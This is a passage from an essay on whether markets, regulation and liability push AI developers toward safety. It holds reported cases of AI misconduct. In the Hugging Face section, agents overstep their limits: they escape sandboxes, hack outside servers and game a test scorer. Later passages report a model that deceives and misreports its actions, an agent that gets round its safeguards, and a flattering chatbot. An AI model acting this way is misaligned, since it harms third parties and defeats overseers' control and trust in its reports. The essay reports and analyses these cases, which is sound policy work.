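| Deployer must reach 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | $48.75m | $12.75m |
| Developer must reach 40 | 40 | 25 | 65 | $35.25m | $45m |
| Developer must reach 50 and deployer 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $43.75m | $43.75m |

The last rule makes the product twice as safe and both companies richer. The companies could have done the same safety work without a regulator, but each would have been tempted to leave it to the other. Under the rule, each can count on the other to do its share.

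Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on deployers backfires in such cases when costs take this general form and both companies would invest in both performance and safety without rules. A weak rule on deployers can still backfire when the companies bargain over how to split the revenue. A rule on the developer alone never backfires. These results are a problem for Ng's proposal to regulate applications and leave models alone, at least if the rules on applications are weak.

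Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to the other model's simpler cost assumptions and its lack of competing deployers and detailed bargaining. So the backfiring result is a good reason to ask how a developer would respond to a rule on its customers, but it is weak evidence that safety would fall. Benjamin Laufer similarly writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best.

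### The assumptions side by side

| Model | What a company gains by doing less for safety | Who suffers from a failure | What competition does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A better chance of finishing first | Every team | More teams bring more danger when none knows its ability |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More of its budget for speed | Every firm | More firms bring more danger |
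| Polborn | A stronger technology | Every player | A second player adds danger, and further ones may reduce it |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Higher profits from moving ahead of the safety threshold | Both firms | Firms race or pace, depending on the danger |
| Gan | Better odds of the prize | Every lab | Labs move much faster than under a common rule |
| Tsoy | Only the money saved | The deployer whose chatbot fails | Deployers spend more than is best for industry profit |
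| Laufer and colleagues | Only the money saved | Both companies, through lower revenue | Not covered, as there is one company of each kind |

Most of the disagreement between the models comes from the second column. In the race models, a company that does less for safety gets ahead of its rivals, whereas in the two product-market models it saves money but sells a worse product. The product-market models fit work that stops an agent from deleting customers' files, and the race models fit tests for rare dangers to people who don't use the product.

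Zuckerberg's prediction that alignment will decide which company wins therefore has reasonable support for everyday faults, but these models don't support it for catastrophes, because the model that fits his prediction best excludes them. The race models give Amodei better support on catastrophes, but they assume a large prize for being first, and Askell and colleagues admit that the advantage of being first may be small.

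### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a race for money and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

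The player who got furthest won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of people's appetite for risk also did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

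The size of the prize may help explain the first result. Two players who chose Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 units each, mostly from splitting the prize. If one switched to Unsafe for a single round, that player would win the whole prize and face only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group. That player's expected payoff would rise to about 99 units, so a little unsafe play was worth the risk in every group.

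Fernández Domingos and Han also found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more later. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being ahead was associated with safer play, but this was statistically significant only in the version of the analysis that accounted for first-round choices.

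The experiment is consistent with the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another, as Fudenberg and Koh would predict when trust is low. It does not show that competition causes unsafe behaviour, because there was no comparison group without rivals. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in the race models a disaster harms everyone. The participants were members of the public who played for a few minutes and had no engineers, customers or regulators to answer to.

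### What the models do not measure

None of these economists estimated a model from the records of frontier developers. They chose the size of the prize, the chance of disaster and the value of safety work, or took them from someone else's scenario. A model can show that five rivals are more dangerous than two under certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

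The models also mostly treat a company as a single decision-maker that knows the odds. In real companies, safety teams and sales teams disagree, and companies may misjudge the danger in the same direction for years. The models also largely omit effects on people outside the industry. Gan's common rule serves the labs' joint interest but ignores customers, who would wait longer for better models, and bystanders, who would also be harmed in a catastrophe, so a rule that served everyone could be stricter or looser.

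Researchers could find some of the missing quantities in developers' records. Developers know how many contracts they lose when a release slips by a month, how many customers leave after a published safety failure, and which tests they shortened to meet a deadline. With those records, researchers could tell which family of models describes a given piece of safety work. For the rare dangers, they could at least estimate what a delay costs the developer.

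## How developers have behaved under commercial pressure

Developers keep private most of the records that could settle this dispute, but they publish safety policies, reasons for delays and sometimes accident reports, which allow a rougher test. If Zuckerberg is right, these documents should show developers fixing the faults customers notice, holding back products that aren't ready and keeping their standards when a rival lowers its own. If his critics are right, they should show that precautions are weakest where no customer is watching, and that developers cite rivals as a reason for promising less. Both sides could be partly right, because their predictions mostly concern different dangers.

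### A fault that users noticed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praising bad business ideas and, in one widely shared exchange, congratulating someone who had stopped taking medication. Complaints spread online, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the older version. No court or regulator had ordered this. The company acted because users objected, as the market argument predicts.

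OpenAI's later explanation fits that argument less well. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this might have made the model more flattering. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, and later called this a mistake. User feedback may therefore have helped to cause the fault, even though later reactions from users led to its removal. Users noticed the flattery because it was blatant, and they might have kept giving good ratings to a model that flattered them a little less.

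### Promises that depend on rivals

Ten days before that update, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that reaches the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development too. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

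The clause makes some sense, because once criminals can get a dangerous ability from one company, another company protects fewer people by withholding it. But if several developers had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful company, much as in Polborn's model. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

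Critics of the framework singled out this clause, according to Fortune (2025). The clause is only a permission and doesn't show that OpenAI lowered any safeguard. Press reports gave more direct evidence of loosening. The Decoder noted that the new framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious set of measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone.

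Competition was a large part of the stated reasons for the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes it to a collective action problem, in which no single party can secure the result that all of them would prefer. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this had not yet happened. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

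In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave more space to other reasons. The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also complained that the federal government had made little progress on safety, and pointed out that no company could provide some protections alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

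A defender of the market can fairly say that Anthropic gave up a promise about future models but kept its existing safeguards. These include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company switched on in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy, which suggests that rivals can copy good practice as well as bad. Anthropic's 2026 version also added public risk reports every three to six months. A promise to install protections that nobody knows how to build may not protect anyone, although the old policy called for a pause in that case.

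The policy's appendix on competitors gives critics of the market their best evidence. In it, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong protections. The appendix contains no such promise for a close race against careless rivals, which is the case that worries those critics. The stated reason doesn't prove the motive, since a company may cite competition because it sounds better than money. But if customers had rewarded the old promise enough, Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to keep it. Its conduct fits the earlier calculations of market incentives, in which a developer pays for cheap precautions voluntarily but resists expensive ones.

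A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July, making five in under five months, a pace legislators could hardly match. That speed helps a company correct mistakes, but it makes the policy a weak guarantee for outsiders.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to stop a model's actions from affecting the outside world. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were meant to work separately found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

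*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found when OpenAI asked them to investigate. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents already had a way to produce answers to the test, and they attacked mainly to learn how its automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check what they thought it checked.

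Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data and login details. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI models escape Sandbox, hack Hugging Face during security test* reported that the company had to rebuild the affected systems and check whether the break-in had exposed its customers' data. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI says its own customers' data and services were unaffected.

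No customer was using the agents when they did this. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which later went on sale, played a smaller part. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so there were no buyers to lose. OpenAI could still lose customers for its other products if the attack lowered their opinion of the company, but only once they heard about it.

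OpenAI learned late that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July. By 20 July it had traced the attack to its agents, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI already had monitors that could have warned it. They read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm when the model plans something dangerous. They covered many training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

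OpenAI had a good reason to leave some safeguards off, since it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. That reason doesn't explain the missing monitors, because a monitor that only watches doesn't limit what a model can do in a test. This case fits the critics' prediction well, since OpenAI did not extend the strong protections on its commercial products to dangerous tests that no customer would see, even though those tests put its own network and other companies' systems at risk.

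Sceptics think poor security is enough to explain the case, without supposing that the AI rebelled. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge said the incident suggested the sandbox was not secure enough, Hindustan Times reported. OpenAI's own account partly supports this. A team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what those signs meant. They fixed the immediate fault, and the tests resumed.

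However, poor security doesn't explain how the agents behaved once they were out. Some noted in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their task and continued, while others called the attack unethical and declined to join. OpenAI therefore blames both its safeguards and its training, which had rewarded some forms of cheating. Even if poor security were the whole explanation, it would still be evidence against relying on the market, because one of the richest AI companies hadn't spent enough on a well-understood precaution. But hackers also break into banks and hospitals, which governments supervise closely, so public oversight wouldn't guarantee good security either.

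The incident is weaker evidence that competition made OpenAI careless. OpenAI attributes it to training and safeguards, not to a deadline or a rival's release, and a company with no competitors could have made the same mistakes. OpenAI was not the only developer to make them. A Meta model in testing breached another company after a contractor gave it internet access, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

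### What OpenAI paused

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The company used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

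OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the attack and the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its next major model. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI therefore slowed down in August 2026 without any assurance that its main rival would, and this turned out to be easier than it is in the race models.

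OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At the revenue rate Mills gives for October, OpenAI takes in that much in less than three hours. The estimate excludes engineers' time and the delay to research, which probably cost far more. The pause was also too short to put the company far behind. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement.

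Some of the changes may outlast the pause. OpenAI now expects staff to halt an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic said it had built a similar tool, Fortune (2026) reported. Developers adopted these fairly modest precautions after a public failure. The episode therefore supports the claim that the industry learns something from small disasters, though Hugging Face bore some of the harm.

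Meta's Alexandr Wang told Axios at the start of September that his company had not yet had to pause any work, though it had increased safety spending. Outsiders can't tell whether that is because Meta was more careful from the start, had less capable models, or set a higher bar for pausing.

### Products held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair the holes before attackers with similar tools found them. Anthropic later announced that it had extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

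Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is probably the best case for those who trust developers to restrain themselves. The company gave up sales because of a danger mainly to people who weren't its customers. The sacrifice was limited, since Anthropic could still work with valuable clients and advertise what its model could do. Its policy also promised delay when it had a clear lead, and the Mythos release is little evidence of what the company would do if a careless rival were just behind.

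OpenAI later took a similar approach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. When the model came out after a delay of about four weeks, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that it was the company's first to reach the Critical level and described stronger protections against harmful hacking. A limited group of organisations got it first, which Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened to the restricted release of Mythos. OpenAI's voluntary framework seems to have constrained the company to some extent, because the Critical label triggers requirements it had written more than a year earlier.

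Zuckerberg's example was Muse, Meta's personal agent, which can send emails, book travel and use a person's payment and health apps. In April 2026 Meta delayed its release to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Reuters that the extra work had allowed the product to reach "the minimum bar we needed to" before people could use it, Katie Paul reported. One addition is a separate system called Sentinel. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

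Employees were still reporting flaws in Muse when Meta launched it on 8 September, a week before Zuckerberg cited its delayed release as proof that companies can pace themselves. In one internal test, the agent got around its safeguards and exposed someone's private photos after a request to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party. Meta expected to spend more than $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026, Paul reported, so it had strong reasons to start selling a product. The delay probably made Muse safer, but Meta set the standard for release and decided for itself that Muse had met it. The delay also concerned the kind of fault the market handles best, because the people whose photos leak are mostly Meta's own users.

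The most expensive decision may have been OpenAI's on 28 September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said safety always involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

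OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day that Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, and shortly before OpenAI's own annual developer conference. That timing counts against the crudest version of the race argument, in which companies care only about matching their rivals. However, OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which was less than a month old, and planned to train the shelved model further for use in later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

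Zuckerberg's theory explains the decision fairly well. A business doesn't want an agent that lies about its work or uses tools without permission, and would soon notice if it did either. An agent that ignores its limits can also harm strangers, as Hugging Face had learned, so this case is like the faulty brakes. The decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would have shelved a model that obeyed its users perfectly but was slightly more useful to a terrorist.

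### Other pressures and missing cases

In September 2026, OpenAI faced pressure from government as well as from customers. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks, Asianet Newsable reported. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra to keep customers, to avoid giving its opponents another scandal, or because its staff thought the model was unsafe, and its announcement is consistent with all three motives.

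Anthropic restricted Mythos and Meta delayed Muse in April, before the attack and the bill that followed it, so fear of that bill can't explain either decision. But both companies already faced other legal pressure. California had passed a law on frontier developers, and American states were suing Meta over Facebook and Instagram. Investors could have pushed for either releasing a model or holding it back, since a company about to sell shares has reason to avoid both a missed release and a scandal.

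A more decisive test would be a case in which a developer accepted a long and costly delay to protect strangers, with a rival close behind and no scandal or lawsuit pressuring it. Mythos comes closest, though Anthropic seems to have been ahead at the time. OpenAI's training pause followed a public embarrassment, and the faults in Muse and GPT-6.1 Astra would have hurt paying users. The opposite case is missing too, since no company has published a record of managers cutting a test for a rare danger because a competitor was about to launch, but a company with such a record would have little reason to publish it.

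This section covers fewer than ten episodes, from only three companies. Google, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek may have behaved better or worse, or may have said less. We also don't know how many releases went ahead on schedule after a worrying test result, so we can't infer from a few famous delays how often developers hold back. Companies also have reasons to publicise restraint, since it makes them look responsible. Journalists reported that OpenAI had shortened its reviews, though Anthropic itself announced that it had weakened its own policy and explained the change at length.

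Even the Hugging Face attack, the best documented of these cases, became public in stages that OpenAI only partly controlled. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI then gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Forlini noted that OpenAI's own report omitted the instructions it had given the agents. METR still called the access an excellent precedent, and by industry standards it was. If Hugging Face had chosen to settle the matter privately, outsiders might never have known about the attack.

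## Liability and insurance as ways to make developers pay for risk

Hugging Face had no contract to cancel with the company whose agents broke into its servers, but it could still have sued. Under liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, a court can make a developer compensate strangers. The other pressures Zuckerberg relies on come from customers and investors, who mostly react to their own losses.

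If courts did this every time and in full, the developer in the earlier example would keep all its tests. Liability is therefore the part of the market argument that could, in principle, deal with harm to outsiders. Whether it does depends largely on what victims must prove and how much money the developer has.

### What changes when the law calls AI a product

Most American accident victims have to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have. Suppose a developer skips a $2 million security check that would have removed a 1% chance of $500 million in damage. The check would have prevented $5 million in damage on average, so a court may well find the developer negligent. If the check had cost $20 million, skipping it would probably have been reasonable, and the victims would bear the loss.

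A company can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) recall a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of duty. By the same reasoning, five developers that all cut three weeks of tests could not excuse themselves by pointing at one another. Kierans and colleagues add that courts may use voluntary safety standards to decide what was reasonable. That possibility could give a developer a reason to promise less in its own safety policy.

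Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply a pure form of it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, where the victim mainly has to prove that the activity caused the harm. Product liability is milder, because the victim must also show that the product was defective. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a cracked bottle, while a design defect affects every unit. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger it should have known about.

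Claims about AI mostly concern design and warnings. To judge a design, many American courts use a risk-utility test, which asks whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger without adding too much expense or losing too much usefulness. A family might argue, for example, that a chatbot should end any conversation about suicide. The court would have to weigh the deaths this might prevent against the harm to people who would lose a conversation that was helping them. Courts weigh similar tradeoffs in negligence cases, so "strict" liability for a design is less strict than it sounds. The main difference is that the court examines the product rather than the company's conduct, so the victim doesn't have to find out who made which mistake.

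Product liability also protects bystanders. A pedestrian can sue a carmaker over faulty brakes without having bought a car. If a chatbot counts as a service instead, an injured stranger would usually have to prove negligence, and the developer could argue that it owed strangers no duty of care. In the economic argument, calling AI a product suggests that buyers can look after themselves. The legal effect of the word is nearly the opposite, because it helps people who had no chance to protect themselves.

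### How courts have classified chatbots

The first important ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025). Those claims included the lack of age checks, according to Moody's article *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*. The judge distinguished these features from the ideas the chatbot expressed.

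Garcia settled before any court reached the merits, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the ruling as leaving open whether the AI counts as a product. Lawyers can disagree about whether it did, because the ruling came at a stage when a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether the case may continue. Other families can cite the ruling, though it doesn't bind other courts.

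In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, claiming wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of service, Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine suit among the dozen cases that a California court coordinated in February 2026. In its filings there, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The families were still pursuing their claims when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on 1 December.

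Social media companies have lost a similar argument in court. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, and on 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that the judge distinguished liability for harmful design from liability for content. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but the judge concluded that it did not protect Instagram's design. Meta expects to win on appeal.

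Some lawsuits seek to make developers pay for harm to people who never used their chatbots. In April 2026, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI. According to Michigan Public (2026), they claim that the company had flagged the shooter's account but didn't alert the authorities, and that ChatGPT was defective because it failed to challenge her. OpenAI faces similar suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, Field (2026) reports that the company argues it isn't responsible when someone uses true information from a chatbot to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not legally a product. The victims amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting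 Claims Still Fail*.

OpenAI's argument about crime has some force, because a library isn't liable when a murderer reads its chemistry books. The argument is weaker if the company could see a plan forming in one account, as the Tumbler Ridge families allege. If courts accept OpenAI's position in full, liability will mostly protect users, whom the market already protects best.

### Europe's directive and the American bills

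EU legislators have defined software as a product in Directive 2024/2853, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. This should help people who struggle to trace harm to an AI model.

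But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of non-professional data. The developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. It could be very useful to developers whose models have abilities that surprise even them. Kierans and colleagues note that the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

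In the United States, Democratic senator Dick Durbin and Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers over careless design, poor warnings, broken promises about the product or unreasonably dangerous defects. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system. Several senators from both parties have called for both criminal and civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

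In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a model bill for American states called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, unless someone else altered the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably foresee and the alteration caused the harm. A developer could not use the defense that the model acted on its own. Victims could recover the full amount from any company in the chain whose conduct was a direct enough cause of the harm, and the companies would then divide the cost. The bill would also void contracts that make deployers cover the developer's liability. This provision is probably one of the bill's better ideas, because an airline that rents a model can rarely test it as thoroughly as the company that built it.

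Courts would still have to find a defect under existing law. They would consider whether people could realistically monitor and stop the model, how well the developer had protected it against theft and misuse, and how independent the testing was. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years. If records were missing, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case, so a company that skipped its tests would have trouble claiming it didn't know about a danger.

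The bill is less clear about models that a developer uses only internally. Its definition of a deployer includes a company that runs a model for its own purposes, which seems to cover cases like the Hugging Face attack. But product liability normally requires that someone has sold or distributed the product, and the bill doesn't expressly drop that requirement. The bill also wouldn't require developers to hold enough money or insurance to pay a large claim.

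### When liability works better than regulation

A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The economist Steven Shavell's 1984 paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* sets out when liability works better than rules imposed in advance. It has the advantage when companies know more than officials about the dangers of their work and how to reduce them. It also tends to cost less to run, since courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while inspectors have to check every company. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it would probably not be sued because victims can't trace the harm to it, are too scattered to act, or learn of the harm too late.

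By these tests, liability works well when an agent deletes a client's files. The developer understands its agent better than an official does, the client knows whom to sue, and the developer can afford to pay. Liability works less well for an attack on a power grid. The developer still knows more about its model than anyone else, but the source of the attack may be hard to establish and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Shavell expected a mixture of liability and regulation to work best where neither was adequate alone.

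### When the harm exceeds the company

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it can't pay what a court orders. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $5 trillion in harm, an expected cost to society of $5 billion. A $2 billion precaution would remove the risk entirely and leave society $3 billion better off on average.

The developer can't lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so at a 0.1% risk its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. It will refuse the $2 billion precaution even if the courts work perfectly and it knows the exact odds. Only a company worth at least $2 trillion would find the precaution worth buying.

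In practice, the incentive from liability may be even weaker. If the developer thinks it has a 50% chance of winning the lawsuit, its expected loss from liability falls to $0.25 billion. Victims might also collect far less than $500 billion, since much of a company's value comes from expected future profits, which the disaster could wipe out. A developer might still buy the precaution out of conscience, fear or a wish to stay alive, which the calculation leaves out, but then liability would not be the reason.

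The problem doesn't affect the frequent, smaller harms now before the courts, because a large developer can pay for them. Some deterrence against catastrophe also remains, because this developer would still pay up to $0.5 billion for a precaution that removed the risk.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk while they can still pay. Weil argues that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous, courts should add punitive damages (a sum on top of compensation) to reflect the larger danger.

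In the example, liability leaves $4.5 billion of the $5 billion expected cost uncovered. Suppose the same flaw also has a 5% chance of causing a minor accident that does $10 million of damage, and that the $2 billion precaution would prevent both accidents. A court could restore the missing incentive by ordering $90 billion in punitive damages after the minor accident, since 5% of $90 billion is $4.5 billion. The developer could afford that, and would then prefer to pay for the precaution.

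The attack on Hugging Face looks like the sort of case Weil has in mind. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its systems, and Amodei thought that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. Ordinary compensation would cover the rebuilding but not the risk of catastrophe.

However, $90 billion is 9,000 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in 2007 that juries may not use them to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. A legislature could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limits.

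A court would also need to know how likely the catastrophe had been, and nobody knows that. If a jury put the risk at 0.01% when it was really 0.1%, it would award roughly a tenth of the right damages. A developer facing a $90 billion bill for a minor accident would also have a strong reason to hide the accident. OpenAI gave outside investigators its agents' transcripts after the July attack, and might have been less willing to do so under Weil's rule. The proposal would probably need a duty to report accidents and heavy penalties for concealment. Even then, it would not help with a catastrophe that had no minor accidents before it.

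### What insurance can add

Another remedy is to make developers buy insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect its client, charge more for bad practice and refuse the worst risks. But insurance creates moral hazard, in which a company takes less care because someone else will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, gives examples of both effects. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research into safer methods. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

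Trout expects insurers to add less value where a product harms its own buyers, because customers already press the maker to fix such faults. Insurers could add the most value for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. Policies usually exclude those, so Trout would require frontier developers to buy cover for catastrophes alone, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through a "captive", an insurer it owns alone, because it would still bear the risk itself.

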